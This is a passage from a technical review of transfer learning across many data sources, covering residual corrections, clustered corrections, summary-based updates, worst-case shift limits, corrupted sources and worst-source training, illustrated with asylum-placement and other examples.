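Even when the sources are weighted well, a small source's predictor must rely either on records from other sources or on very few of its own. A residual correction starts from the pooled predictor and uses the source's own records only to learn where that predictor is wrong.

### Transfer residual learning

Jain and Bansak call the basic method transfer residual learning. They train a base model on the records from all cantons, and a second model on one canton's residuals, which are the outcomes there minus the base model's predictions. If the base model predicts a 30% chance of employment for a person and the second model predicts a residual of 6 percentage points, the final prediction is 36%. Either model can be any type, such as a linear regression or a random forest.

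The method helps only if the second model is restrained in some way. In the example of sites A and C, correcting each group by its average residual reproduces the local predictor. Suppose that the analyst adds only a fraction s of that correction. The excess risk is then

(1 − s)² × pooled excess risk + s² × local excess risk.

With 164 records from site A, the pooled and local predictors both have an excess risk of 0.0025, and adding half of the correction to the pooled predictor reduces it to 0.00125. With 50 records, the best fraction of the correction to add is about 0.23, which gives an excess risk of 0.0019, compared with 0.0025 for the pooled predictor and 0.0082 for the local one. With 4,000 records, the best fraction is 0.96.

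*Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) derives a similar formula for linear models that fit their training data exactly. The corrected model's risk is the pooled risk times a shrinkage factor, plus the variance from fitting the correction. In other models, a limit on tree depth or a penalty on large coefficients can serve the same purpose as s.

### Earlier offset methods

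Residual learning existed long before it was applied to many small sources. Jain and Bansak relate it to stacking, which dates from 1992 and trains one model on the predictions of others, and to gradient boosting, which repeatedly fits new models to the remaining errors. It also resembles fine-tuning, in which an analyst keeps training an existing model on data from a new population.

*Transfer learning for causal forest* (2026) describes a 2014 offset algorithm with an additional step. After learning the difference between source and target from a few target outcomes, the analyst uses it to adjust the source outcomes, then trains a final model on the adjusted source records and the target records together. In 2015, Wang and Schneider bounded this algorithm's error for kernel ridge regression.

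The method in *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2021) is for models with many coefficients. It first fits a pooled model, then uses the target data to estimate how the target's coefficients differ from the pooled ones. A penalty on the absolute size of these differences sets many of them to zero. This suits a hospital where two or three risk factors work differently, but it is less suited to a dense shift, in which every coefficient changes a little.

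Some offset methods also select which sources to pool. *Transfer learning for functional linear regression via control variates* (2026) describes one that pools only the sources that seem unlikely to worsen predictions for the target, and then adds an offset.

Using the same target records to fit both the base model and the correction makes the residuals too small, because the base model has already adapted to those records. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) takes a base model trained on source data alone, divides the target records into folds, and corrects each fold with a model trained on the others. Splitting the data leaves fewer records for each fit, which is a problem when there are few target records. *High-dimensional transfer learning with unaligned ordinal responses* (2026) uses every target record twice on its real data to make fuller use of the records,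 although this adds a term to the error bound.

### Sharing a correction between sources

With 50 records, even a simple correction is noisy. Clustered transfer residual learning (CTRL), Jain and Bansak's main proposal, trains the correction on records from several cantons. The base model still uses all of them. For each target canton, the procedure is:

1. Set aside a random fifth of the training records. On the rest, train the base model and a separate residual model for every canton.
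2. For each set-aside person in the target canton, predict the residual with every canton's residual model, as if the person lived there.
3. Find the cluster of cantons whose predictions, averaged in proportion to the cantons' sizes, come closest to the actual residuals. The cluster must include the target canton.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and rank the cantons by how often they appear in the best cluster.
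5. Add cantons to the cluster in that order, up to a total of ten. At each size, train one residual model on the cluster's combined records and measure its error on set-aside people from the target canton, again over many splits.
6. Take the smallest cluster whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest.

In step 3, let R_i be the actual residual of person i, r_im the residual that canton m's model predicts for that person, and n_m the number of records from canton m. The variable z_m is 1 if canton m is in the cluster and 0 otherwise. The search minimises

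Σ_i (R_i − Σ_m z_m n_m r_im / Σ_m z_m n_m)².

Suppose the actual residuals in the target canton average 0.05. A model fit to the target's 100 records predicts 0.11. A model fit to 300 records from a second canton predicts 0.03, and one fit to 400 records from a third predicts −0.06. Averaging the first two predictions, weighted by number of records, gives (100 × 0.11 + 300 × 0.03)/400 = 0.05, which matches the actual average. Adding the third canton would change the prediction to −0.005.

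The one-standard-error rule in step 6 favours small clusters. If the average error is 0.100 for the target canton alone, 0.096 for a cluster of three and 0.095 for a cluster of six, and the standard error is 0.002, the rule picks the cluster of three. If the error for the target canton alone is within one standard error of the lowest, the method reduces to ordinary transfer residual learning.

Jain and Bansak used 250 splits for each stage. To save time, they limited each search to five to seven randomly chosen cantons. The whole procedure took about three hours for 25,000 records on an eight-core computer. They warn that it may be too slow for thousands of sources.

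### Why the search can average separate models

Step 3 averages models that were trained separately, but the final predictor uses one residual model trained on the combined records. Proposition 5.1 in the paper gives conditions under which the two have nearly the same error on the target:

- The inputs divide people into fixed groups, called leaves, and the residual model predicts a single value in each.
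- Covariate shift is negligible at the level of the leaves, so each leaf contains almost the same share of people in every source.
- The outcomes are bounded.

For any fixed source weights, the jointly trained predictor then has the same expected squared error as the weighted average of separate models, apart from a term that vanishes as the samples grow. This is because least squares predicts the average residual in each leaf, and the average over the combined records is the average of the sources' averages, weighted by each source's number of records in that leaf. If all sources have the same share of their people in any given leaf, these weights are the same in every leaf.

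This saves a lot of computation. With 26 cantons, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible clusters contain a given canton. The analyst can compare them using only 26 residual models instead of training a new one for each cluster.

Sites A and B differ by covariate shift. If they have the same number of records, the search gives each site's model a weight of one half. But B has twice as many people with X = 1, so a model trained on the combined records gives B a weight of two thirds for those people. The condition is plausible for Swiss cantons, because officials assigned people to them more or less at random. It is much less plausible for American states, or for sources made up of different age groups.

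### What the theory credits

Proposition B.1 applies the random-shift model to a fixed cluster. The expected excess risk equals the product of the error factor for pooling the cluster's records and the sum of the noise variances in the leaves. The two-source formula for pooling is a special case.

The choice of sources can matter more than their total size. Suppose a target has 100 records. Pooling them with three sources of 300 records each, which shift independently with strength 0.002, lowers the error factor from 0.0100 to about 0.0015. Adding a fourth source with 2,000 records and a shift strength of 0.05 would raise it to about 0.0226, more than twice the error factor of the target's data alone.

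The pooled base model cancels out in the proof. In a given leaf, let b be the base model's prediction and a the average outcome in the cluster. The average residual is a − b, so the final prediction is

b + (a − b) = a.

The result would be the same if the base model always predicted zero. Proposition B.1 therefore explains why good clusters help, but not why one should start with a pooled predictor. The base model can help only if the residual model is simpler than the local relation or is shrunk towards zero.

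The proposition also treats the cluster as fixed, but in practice the analyst chooses it from the data. If a canton has 50 training records, each split sets aside about ten of its people. With a residual variance of about 0.1, which is typical of the Swiss data, the average residual of ten people has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so some cantons will seem similar to the target by chance. Repeating the splits makes the ranking more stable, but it reuses the same 50 people.

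### Experiments on five data sets

Jain and Bansak compared pooled, local, corrected and clustered predictors on five data sets:

- synthetic data on 40,000 people in 50 locations, some of which have similar relations between inputs and outcome;
- about 30,000 asylum seekers in the 26 Swiss cantons;
- 470,442 American adults, with the states as sources and completion of high school as the outcome;
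- 47,865 partly synthetic patient records, with 28 groups by race, sex and age as sources and chronic illness as the outcome;
- 84,449 British asylum decisions, with 103 nationalities as sources and approval as the outcome.

For the Swiss placement problem, they considered a ranking score more relevant than squared error. For each canton, they took the 20% of people with the highest predicted chance of finding work there. They then looked only at those whom officials had assigned to that canton and calculated how many of them found work.

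With random forests, this score was 0.394 for the pooled predictor, 0.375 for local ones, 0.400 with a correction and 0.401 with clustering. Each figure has a standard error of 0.004, so the extra 0.001 from clustering could easily be noise. The correction's gain of 0.006 over the pooled predictor is only one and a half standard errors, so it isn't clear from random forests alone either. But the corrected predictor also beat the pooled one with the other three model types, by 0.015 for linear regression, 0.014 for single decision trees and 0.006 for Bayesian additive regression trees, which combine many small trees.

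The mean squared errors of random forests were:

| Data set | Pooled | Local | Corrected | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.215 | 0.191 | 0.176 | 0.170 |
| Swiss asylum seekers | 0.096 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Education | 0.151 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Health | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| British asylum decisions | 0.193 | 0.191 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

The standard errors are at most 0.001. The correction clearly reduced the error in the Swiss data and clustering clearly reduced it in the British data, but neither helped measurably in the other dataset. The health results for the pooled, corrected and clustered predictors are within a standard error of one another.

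Clustering is meant mainly for small sources, and in the synthetic data it helped them considerably. For the smallest third of locations, the error of linear regression was 0.227 when pooled, 0.164 when local, 0.160 with a correction and 0.146 with clustering, with standard errors of at most 0.004. But on the four real or partly real data sets, clustering never lowered the error for small sources by more than 0.003 compared with an ordinary correction, and most of the differences were within the standard errors.

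The synthetic data favour the method. Jain and Bansak generated groups of similar locations for it to find, and gave the local relations 70% of the weight partly because residual learning gained more at that setting. They therefore left these results out of their overall comparison.

The synthetic data allow a direct test of the clusters because the true groups are known. Each method was scored on the three locations it considered most similar to the target, with more weight on the closest. CTRL scored 0.83 out of 1, while ranking locations by the Wasserstein distance between their residuals scored 0.31. This distance measures how far the residuals of one location would have to move to reproduce the distribution of another's.

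The Wasserstein distance does not depend on which people have which residuals. Suppose the pooled predictor is five points too low for women and five too high for men in one location, and the reverse in another. If both locations have as many men as women and the same noise, their residual distributions are identical, although they need opposite corrections. A third method, which correlated the locations' residuals, scored only 0.07.

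The clusters in real data are hard to interpret. In the education data, Alaska's correction also used records from Hawaii, Montana and North Carolina, while Washington's used California, Nevada, Arkansas, Idaho and Nebraska. Jain and Bansak suggest reasons for some of these combinations, such as the military presence in both Alaska and Hawaii, but warn against overinterpreting them.

They also state that their theory covers random shifts, not adversarial ones. The search compares past residuals, so a cluster that fitted well last year is not guaranteed to fit if someone then changes the rules in the target canton. The analyst could learn another correction from new outcomes in that canton, but against a worst-case shift, the number of outcomes needed depends on how complicated the change may be.

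### Correcting from subgroup summaries

Sometimes the target supplies no individual records. A hospital might publish only the number of patients in each age group and their average inputs and outcomes. Zhang and Rothenhäusler developed SAGE, the Summary Adapted Gradient Estimator, for this situation. It adjusts the parameters of a predictor trained on one source instead of fitting a second model to individual residuals.

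The method uses gradients, which measure how the loss on a record would change if each parameter rose slightly. At the fitted parameters, the average gradient over the source records is zero. In the target it is usually not zero, and its value indicates how the parameters should change. The analyst

1. regresses the source records' gradients on subgroup membership, and on the inputs and outcome within each subgroup;
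2. multiplies the regression coefficients by the differences between the target's summaries and the source's, which gives an estimate of the target's average gradient;
3. updates the parameters with the formula

new parameters = old parameters − γ H⁻¹ × estimated gradient,

where H is the matrix of average second derivatives of the loss and γ is the length of the step.

If the predictor is just a single employment rate, the formula moves the source's rate a fraction γ of the way to the target's reported rate. In general, the best fraction under random shift is

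γ* = (1/n_s + δ²)/(1/n_s + δ² + 1/n_t),

where n_s is the number of source records and n_t is the number of people behind the target's summaries. Suppose that 1,000 source records give a rate of 0.35, that a summary of 200 people in the target gives 0.29, and that the shift strength δ² is 0.004. Then γ* is 0.5 and the new estimate is 0.32. An analyst who ignored the shift would set δ² to zero and move only a sixth of the way, to 0.34.

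Zhang and Rothenhäusler prove that any step shorter than twice γ* reduces the expected excess risk in large samples. An analyst who ignores the shift takes too short a step, so the correction still helps, though less than a step of γ* would. Entropy balancing reweights source records until their averages match the target's summaries. Zhang and Rothenhäusler also show that in large samples this is equivalent to a full step of γ = 1, which is too long when the summaries are noisy.

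One test of SAGE used daily sales of 50 items in ten stores. A linear model trained on 5,000 records from one store was used to predict sales in each of the other nine, with item-level summaries of 300 records. SAGE had a lower error than the source-only model in all nine stores, and came close to the error of the best step chosen with the test data. Entropy balancing did as well or better in three stores and worse in six.

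The sales data fitted the random-shift model fairly well. A second test used American health surveys at least ten years apart to predict the level of lead in people's blood, and here diagnostic plots showed clear departures from the model. The average squared errors over 15 pairs of years were:

| Method | Summaries of 800 people | Summaries of 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 0.107 | 0.107 |
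| Step that ignores the shift | 0.083 | 0.106 |
| Full step | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| SAGE | 0.074 | 0.085 |
| Entropy balancing | 0.087 | 0.095 |

With 800 people, the estimated step was almost a full step. With ten people, choosing the step length added a small gain on average, and in some pairs of years a full step was worse than no correction.

In a third test, Zhang and Rothenhäusler trained a neural network on California data to predict Medicare payments to hospitals, then updated only its last layer using summaries of 80 records from each of seven Midwestern states. The error fell by 26–39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, but hardly changed in Indiana and Missouri.

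SAGE takes a single step based on the slope and curvature of the loss near the source's parameters. This approximation may be poor if the target's best parameters are far from the source's. SAGE also needs many different summaries to estimate δ², not just many people in each summary.

### Correcting from early outcomes

For next year's newcomers there are no outcomes at all, but there may be early results from people who arrived recently. An agency that places asylum seekers in 2018 knows the two-year employment of people who arrived by 2016, and the one-year employment of those who arrived by 2017. Bansak and colleagues compare three ways to predict two-year employment, Y₂, from the inputs X and one-year employment, Y₁:

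- The standard method trains a model of Y₂ on the older cohort.
- The proxy method trains a model of Y₁ on the more recent cohort and uses it as a prediction of Y₂.
- The hybrid method uses the older cohort to learn how Y₂ depends on both Y₁ and X. It then fills in the missing values of Y₂ for the recent cohort and trains a model of the filled-in values on X.

The hybrid method is equivalent to adding a residual correction to the standard method's prediction. The correction is the average difference, among recent arrivals with the same inputs, between the filled-in outcome and the standard prediction. Suppose 20% of an older group found work in their first year. Of these, 70% had work in the second year, compared with 20% of the others, so the overall second-year rate was 30%. If 30% of a similar recent group found work in their first year, the filled-in rate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35%,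 and the correction is +5 points.

Bansak and colleagues prove that, under random shifts and with unlimited data, the error is a sum of terms of the form

strength of shift × sensitivity to that shift.

Let κ₂ be the strength of the shift between the older and the recent cohort, and κ₁ the strength of the shift between the recent cohort and the new arrivals. Leaving out terms that involve the product of both strengths, the mean squared errors are:

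- standard: κ₂ E[Var(Y₂ | X)] + κ₁ E[Var(Y₂ | X)];
- hybrid: κ₂ E[Var(Y₂ | Y₁, X)] + κ₁ E[Var(Y₂ | X)].

Knowing Y₁ reduces the unexplained variance of Y₂, so the hybrid method is less sensitive to the older shift. If both shifts have strength 0.01, and the unexplained variance is 0.10 without Y₁ and 0.04 with it, then the standard method has an error of 0.0020 and the hybrid method has an error of 0.0014. The proxy method has an additional error that does not depend on any shift, because one-year employment differs from two-year employment even on average.

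They tested the methods on asylum seekers in the Netherlands, with 35 labour market regions as the possible locations. The outcome was the share of a person's first two years spent in work, and the target was people who arrived between June and August 2018. One-year employment explained 62.5% of the variance in two-year employment. They also repeated the test after scrambling half of the one-year outcomes, which weakened the proxy, or half of the older cohort's inputs, which strengthened the shift. The mean squared errors were:

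| Data | Standard | Proxy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.0101 | 0.0094 | 0.0075 |
| Weaker proxy | 0.0101 | 0.0136 | 0.0098 |
| Stronger shift | 0.0126 | 0.0097 | 0.0087 |
| Both | 0.0124 | 0.0135 | 0.0122 |

On the actual data, the hybrid method's error was 25% lower than the standard method's and 20% lower than the proxy method's. Each person's true expected outcome in each region is unknown, so the researchers measured these errors against a model trained on all the data, including the 2018 arrivals. Placements based on the hybrid method also had the largest estimated employment gains on the actual data, closely followed by those based on the proxy method.

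A second test used the school records of 3,033 children in Tennessee to predict their second-grade test scores. The proxies' correlations with the outcome ranged from 0.18 for kindergarten attendance to 0.81 for first-grade scores. In every comparison, the hybrid method roughly matched or beat the better of the other two methods. However, the researchers created the shifts artificially by scrambling some of the children's inputs. Scrambling always weakens the relation between inputs and outcome, so these shifts had a preferred direction.

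The hybrid method can do worse than the standard one if the recent cohort is unusual. Bansak and colleagues give the example of a pandemic year, where the correction would carry the effects of the pandemic over to people who arrive after conditions have returned to what they were. The standard method can also be better when there is hardly any shift and the older cohort is larger, because filling in outcomes for a small recent cohort mainly adds noise.

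## Why worst-case shifts break the guarantees

The guarantees for source weights, shared corrections and SAGE's step length all depend on the gap between a source and the target being a random error with mean zero. They fail if a single cause shifts every source in the same direction, or if the analyst has to allow for the most harmful shift.

### Errors in the same direction

Let g₁, …, g_K be the amounts by which K sources overstate the target's employment rate. The squared error of their average is

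(sum of all g_k² + sum of all products g_k g_l with k ≠ l) / K².

If the gaps are independent and have mean zero, the products average to zero. For ten sources that are each typically off by 0.05, only the ten squares of 0.0025 remain, so the expected squared error is 0.025/100, or 0.00025. If all ten sources overstate the rate by 0.05, each of the 90 products is also 0.0025, and the squared error is 0.25/100, or 0.0025, the same as for one source.

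Adding more sources of the same kind or changing the source weights cannot reduce this error, because every source has the same error of 0.05, and combining them with any weights that add up to 1 leaves it at 0.05.

### Shifts that the inputs do not reveal

Estimating the shift strength δ² from the covariates fails if a worst-case shift changes P(Y | X) but not P(X), as between sites A and C. The covariate averages then differ only by sampling error, so the estimate is about zero no matter how much the outcomes have shifted.

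Methods that rely on this estimate will give such a source too much weight. Suppose there are 100 records from the target and 1,000 from a source where everyone's chance of being employed is 0.1 higher, and the outcome variance is about 0.25. With δ² set to zero, the source gets 91% of the weight, as in plain pooling, so the estimated employment rate is too high by 0.091 on average. Its expected squared error is about 0.0085, more than three times the 0.0025 from using the target records alone. The usual 95% interval would extend only about 0.03 in each direction and would almost always miss the true rate.

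Zhang and Rothenhäusler's data usefulness coefficient would be 0.91 for this source, the highest possible value for its size. An analyst who ranked sources by the coefficient would choose this source over an equally large one with slightly different inputs and correct outcomes.

### Two targets with the same data

A cleverer method cannot solve this problem. Imagine an analyst who has any number of source records and the target's inputs, but no outcomes from the target. Everyone in the target has the same chance of finding work, which is either 0.2 or 0.8, and nothing else differs between the two cases. The analyst's data look the same in both, so any method makes the same prediction p. The average of the two squared errors is

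½(p − 0.2)² + ½(p − 0.8)² = (p − 0.5)² + 0.09.

At least one of the errors must therefore be 0.09 or more. The analyst's best prediction is 0.5, and more source records would not help.

If the target's rate may lie up to h above or below some value and the data don't indicate where, no method can guarantee a squared error below h². The random-shift model avoids this limit by treating large shifts as improbable. If a source has a rate of 0.5 and δ² is 0.002, the target's rate has a standard deviation of about 0.022. A target rate of 0.2 or 0.8 would be more than 13 standard deviations from 0.5, so the model's assumptions rule out both values even though the data don't.

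*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions in general. Source data doesn't help provide a guarantee for every possible target when nothing is known about how far the target lies from the sources. If the target's maximum distance from each source is known, the target must lie in the overlap of the regions within those distances.

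For a yes-or-no outcome, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between two rates. Suppose two sources have rates of 0.30 and 0.40, and the target's rate is within 0.08 of each. The target's rate must then be between 0.32 and 0.38, so predicting 0.35 guarantees a squared error of at most 0.0009. With either source alone, the bound would be 0.0064. Additional sources can therefore help even in the worst case, but only if they differ from one another and the analyst knows the distances.

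### What target outcomes can repair

A few outcomes from the target are enough to tell a rate of 0.2 from a rate of 0.8. With ten outcomes, a guess based on the majority is wrong about 2% of the time. A residual correction can therefore work against a worst-case shift, but the number of outcomes it needs depends on how complicated the shift may be.

Suppose that the target has 50 equally large groups of people, that the analyst has two outcomes from each, and that the outcomes have a noise variance of 0.25. Estimating one constant correction from all 100 outcomes adds an error of 0.25/100, or 0.0025. Estimating a separate correction for each group adds 0.25/2, or 0.125. The table shows the total squared error for two shifts that each put the pooled predictor off by 0.3:

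| Shift | No correction | One constant | Separate correction per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high by 0.3 in every group | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 0.125 |
| Too high by 0.3 in half of the groups, too low by 0.3 in the rest | 0.09 | 0.0925 | 0.125 |

The constant almost eliminates the error from the first shift but doesn't help with the second, because the residuals in the second average to zero. The separate corrections are worse than no correction in both cases. If the analyst knew which groups had moved up, two constants would reduce the error to 0.005. But there are about 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25 groups from 50, and a worst-case shift could use any of them.

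Adding only part of each group's correction helps somewhat. The best fraction here is 0.42, which gives an error of 0.052, but the analyst has to know the size of the shift to choose it.

With 5,000 target outcomes, separate corrections would reduce the error to 0.0025 for any shift between the groups. A local predictor that estimates 50 rates from the same outcomes has the same error, so the pooled predictor adds nothing once there is enough target data to correct for any shift.

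### Sources with the same best classifier

Pooling can fall short even when the same classifier is best in every source and in the target. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) studies this case for binary classification, where the sources may differ in their inputs and in how noisy their labels are.

They measure the value of a source by its transfer exponent ρ, which satisfies

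excess risk in the target ≤ C × (excess risk in the source)^(1/ρ)

for every classifier in the class, where C is a constant. Roughly, n records from the source are then worth n^(1/ρ) records from the target. With ρ = 2, for example, 10,000 source records are worth about 100 target records. A source may have a large exponent because it contains few people near the boundary between yes and no, where classifiers disagree.

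An analyst who knew the exponents could pool the best sources and leave out the rest. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that no method can always match that analyst's accuracy using the data alone. Their result depends on a noise parameter β between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the right label is clearly more likely than the wrong one for every input. It applies when β is below 1, each source has fewer than 2/β − 1 records, and there are very many sources. Under these conditions, for any method that uses only the data, there is a problem on which it does no better than the target's own records allow, up to a constant factor. A method that also knows how the sources rank can reach any desired accuracy on the same problem.

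A simplified version of their construction shows why. An analyst knows the right label for every input except one, x₁. In a few informative sources, every record is at x₁ and has the right label. In the noisy sources, 1% of the records are at x₁, and their labels are right barely more than half the time. Each source supplies two records. Among 40 million noisy sources, about 1,000 will by chance have both records at x₁ with the right label, and about 1,000 will have both at x₁ with the wrong label. The difference between these two counts has a standard deviation of about 45, so ten informative sources would go unnoticed. If the analyst knew which sources were informative, a single record from one of them would reveal the right label for x₁.

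Hanneke and Kpotufe also show that plain pooling is nearly optimal if β equals 1, or if the good sources supply a fixed share of all the data, however small, so that noisy sources cannot outnumber them without limit.

The analyst can also use a ranking of the sources without knowing their exponents. The analyst pools the best source, then the best two, and so on. At each step, the analyst rules out classifiers that fit the pool significantly worse than the best classifier for that pool. Any classifier that is never ruled out will do. The ranking can be approximate, because mistakes matter only if they move a source across the ideal cut-off. For data that drift over time, the analyst might rank recent years first.

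They also show that which data to pool depends on the target population. In one example, two populations have the same best classifier, and pooling their data works well for one. For the other, the pooled classifier has an expected excess risk of at least 1/4, much worse than a classifier trained on that population's own few records.

The limit on records per source makes the theorem rather narrow. With β = 0.5, it covers only sources with at most two records. Hanneke and Xu (2026) remove this limit in *When More Data Doesn't Help* and prove a similar result for any number of records per source. In their construction even the better sources are noisy, so a source's own records do not show whether it is one of the better ones.

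The theorem requires at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) sources if each has n records. With β = 0.5, that is ten billion sources of ten records each, or 10²⁰⁰ sources of 100 records each, so the theorem does not apply to 26 cantons. Hanneke and Xu note that pooling is nearly optimal in this setting when the number of sources is small compared with the number of records in each. They leave open the cases in between.

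Pooling is nearly the best data-only method in the paper's main construction, but it fails in another of the paper's examples, where a different method succeeds. Suppose that one source has 1,000 records, 90% of them correctly labeled, and that 9,999 other sources of the same size have labels assigned by coin toss. The majority label in the pool is wrong about 40% of the time. An analyst who looked at each source separately would see that one has 900 identical labels, 25 standard deviations more than expected by chance. The paper's method uses each source only to rule out classifiers that its own records contradict. The random sources rule out none, so the informative source determines the result.

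### Corrupted sources

These theorems assume that every record is an honest observation. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) covers the case where some sources supply false data. It assumes that all honest sources share the target's distribution, and that an adversary who knows the learning method can replace all the records of a fraction α of the sources.

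They prove that learning is still possible if fewer than half of the sources are corrupt. For every pair of sources, their method finds the largest difference in average loss that any predictor in the class has between the two. It keeps a source only if this difference is small for at least half of the other sources, then trains an ordinary model on the data that remains. Since most sources are honest, any source it keeps must be close to an honest one, and so does little harm even if it is corrupt.

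Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk is at most

1/√(kn) + α/√n,

where k is the number of honest sources and n the number of records in each source. With 25 sources of 400 records, five of them corrupt, this is 0.011 + 0.010 = 0.021. A single honest source on its own would have 1/√400, or 0.05. Honest hospitals could therefore gain from sharing data even if some participants are malicious.

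The gain is much smaller if the adversary can inspect all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt. The bound then contains the fourth root of α instead of α, which raises the total in this example to 0.045. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that their method of proof causes this increase and that the true value is lower.

Merging all the records and training one model on them does not work, even with a training method designed to resist bad data. Konstantinov and colleagues show that the adversary can then cause an error rate above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability above 1/20, however many records there are. When a fifth of the sources are corrupt (α = 0.2), this error threshold is about 3%. The learner therefore needs to know which source each record came from.

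The third theorem shows that if a fixed fraction α of the sources is corrupt and each source has n records, no method can guarantee an error rate below about α/(8n), however many sources there are. Lowering this limit requires more records from each source. The limit is low in practice, at less than 0.0001 with 400 records per source and a fifth of the sources corrupt.

The assumption that honest sources are alike is a serious restriction. The filter would treat a hospital with unusual patients as corrupt and discard its records, even if the goal were to make predictions for that hospital. It would also accept all ten sources in the example at the start of this section, because they agree perfectly.

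### Training for the worst source

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise its largest loss on any single source. Ordinary training can neglect a source with high loss if that source is small. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) constructs artificial data in which the model with the lowest average loss does well on most groups but has large losses on a few.

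*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes that the guarantee of group DRO covers the sources and any mixture of them. The guarantee does not extend to other targets. If ten sources all have an employment rate of 0.35, every mixture of them does too, so the guarantee does not cover a target whose rate is 0.30.

For known sources, the price is a higher average loss. Suppose 95% of the records come from sites like A and 5% from sites like C. As before, group DRO uses C's rates for everyone. A minimax-regret method instead minimises the largest excess loss, meaning the loss above what the best predictor for that source would have. It chooses rates halfway between A's and C's:

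| Aim of training | Loss at sites like A | Loss at sites like C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.187 | 0.228 | 0.189 |
| Lowest worst loss (group DRO) | 0.197 | 0.219 | 0.198 |
| Lowest worst excess loss (minimax regret) | 0.1895 | 0.2215 | 0.191 |

Group DRO lowers the loss at C by 0.009 and raises it by 0.010 at sites with 19 times as many people. Minimax regret achieves most of the improvement at C with about a quarter of the increase in average loss. But to use it, the analyst needs to know the lowest possible loss for each source, which is hard to estimate for a source with 50 records.

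Maximin methods choose the model that explains the most variance in its worst source, the one where it explains least. If a single input with variance 1 has effects of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the outcome in three sources, the maximin effect is 0.2, the value closest to zero. It explains a variance of 0.04 in the worst source and 0.093 on average, while the mean effect of 0.33 explains 0.022 in the worst source and 0.111 on average. If the effect were negative in one source and positive in another, the maximin effect would be zero, so the method keeps only effects that have the same direction in every source.

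In *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, Guo (2020) extends the maximin effect to a target with known inputs but no outcomes. The usual confidence intervals can be wrong for this effect because its estimate may not follow a standard distribution, even in large samples. Guo constructs valid intervals with a sampling method and applies the method to genetic data on yeast colony growth in several environments.

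A milder form of worst-case training limits how much of the target can come from one source. Zhang and colleagues describe the equivalent for classes of images. If no class can make up more than 1/k of the target, the worst-case loss is the average of the k largest class losses. For ten hospitals, three with losses of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 and seven with a loss of 0.15 each, the worst-case loss is 0.30 for k = 1, 0.24 for k = 3 and 0.177, the ordinary average, for k = 10. The analyst can choose a k between these extremes, but has to justify it.

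### Measured gains and costs

In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested worst-source training on language models. The models had already learned from general text and received further training on two to four sources, such as mathematics problems and instructions to follow. The method keeps a running estimate of the loss on each source, with more weight on recent steps. It adds a bonus for sources that it has not used for some time, and takes the next batch of data from the source with the highest total. (Regret here means the gap from the best achievable worst-source loss, added up over training, which is different from the excess loss on each source.)

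They compared this with drawing equally from all sources, in three kinds of training. The accuracies in percent were:

| Training and model | Worst source, equal sampling | Worst source, their method | Average, equal sampling | Average, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Imitating example answers, Llama3.1-8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
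| Learning from preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Learning from preferences, Llama3.2-3B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on common-sense questions, GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

Accuracy on the worst source rose in all six comparisons, by between 1.4 and 7 percentage points. Average accuracy rose in three comparisons and fell by at most 1.5 points in the other three. It may have fallen so little, or not at all, because equal sampling had left some sources undertrained. Over three runs of the first preference experiment, the gain on the worst source was 2.6 points, with a spread of about one point, so the smaller gains in the table may be partly chance.

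A rival method, AutoMixAlign, chooses sources by their excess loss over specialist models, each trained on one source. In the preference experiments, its better variant reached 80.3% on the worst source with Qwen, compared with 79.3% for Zang and colleagues' method, and both reached 77.4% with Llama. AutoMixAlign requires an additional model for every source, while Zang and colleagues' method hardly increased training time.

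A different source became the worst 20 to 41 times per 1,000 training steps on average, depending on the kind of training. Fixed source weights would not have followed these changes. But the models had at most nine billion parameters, and the theory assumes convex losses, which neural networks do not have. The tests also used the training sources or closely related tasks, so they provide little evidence about a target outside the pool.

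### The same prediction for every source

Group DRO, minimax-regret and maximin methods produce one predictor for all sources. Jain and Bansak point out that this makes group DRO unsuitable for placing asylum seekers, because placement depends on the differences between cantons.

Including the canton as an input does not solve the problem. If the model is flexible enough to make unrelated predictions for each canton, the lowest worst-case loss comes from fitting each canton separately, which makes the predictions as noisy as those of local predictors.

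Konstantinov and colleagues cite an earlier result on learning when some sources are corrupt. If the honest sources have different inputs but the same labelling rule, a learner can find a good predictor for each of them, but not one shared predictor that is good for all of them.

### Separate predictors with limited pooling

Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, give each source its own predictor and limit how far the other sources can influence it. In the simplest case, each of K sources has n records and the aim is to estimate its mean. The method chooses a common centre θ and a separate estimate θ_k for each source by minimising

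Σ_k [loss of θ_k on source k + λ |θ_k − θ|].

If a source's own average is within λ of the centre, its estimate is the centre. Otherwise, its estimate is its own average moved towards the centre by λ. If the centre is 0.30 and λ is 0.08, a source with an average of 0.35 gets 0.30 and one with an average of 0.50 gets 0.42. The estimate is never more than λ from the source's own average, whatever the other sources contain. The centre is a robust average, so a few extreme sources have little effect on it.

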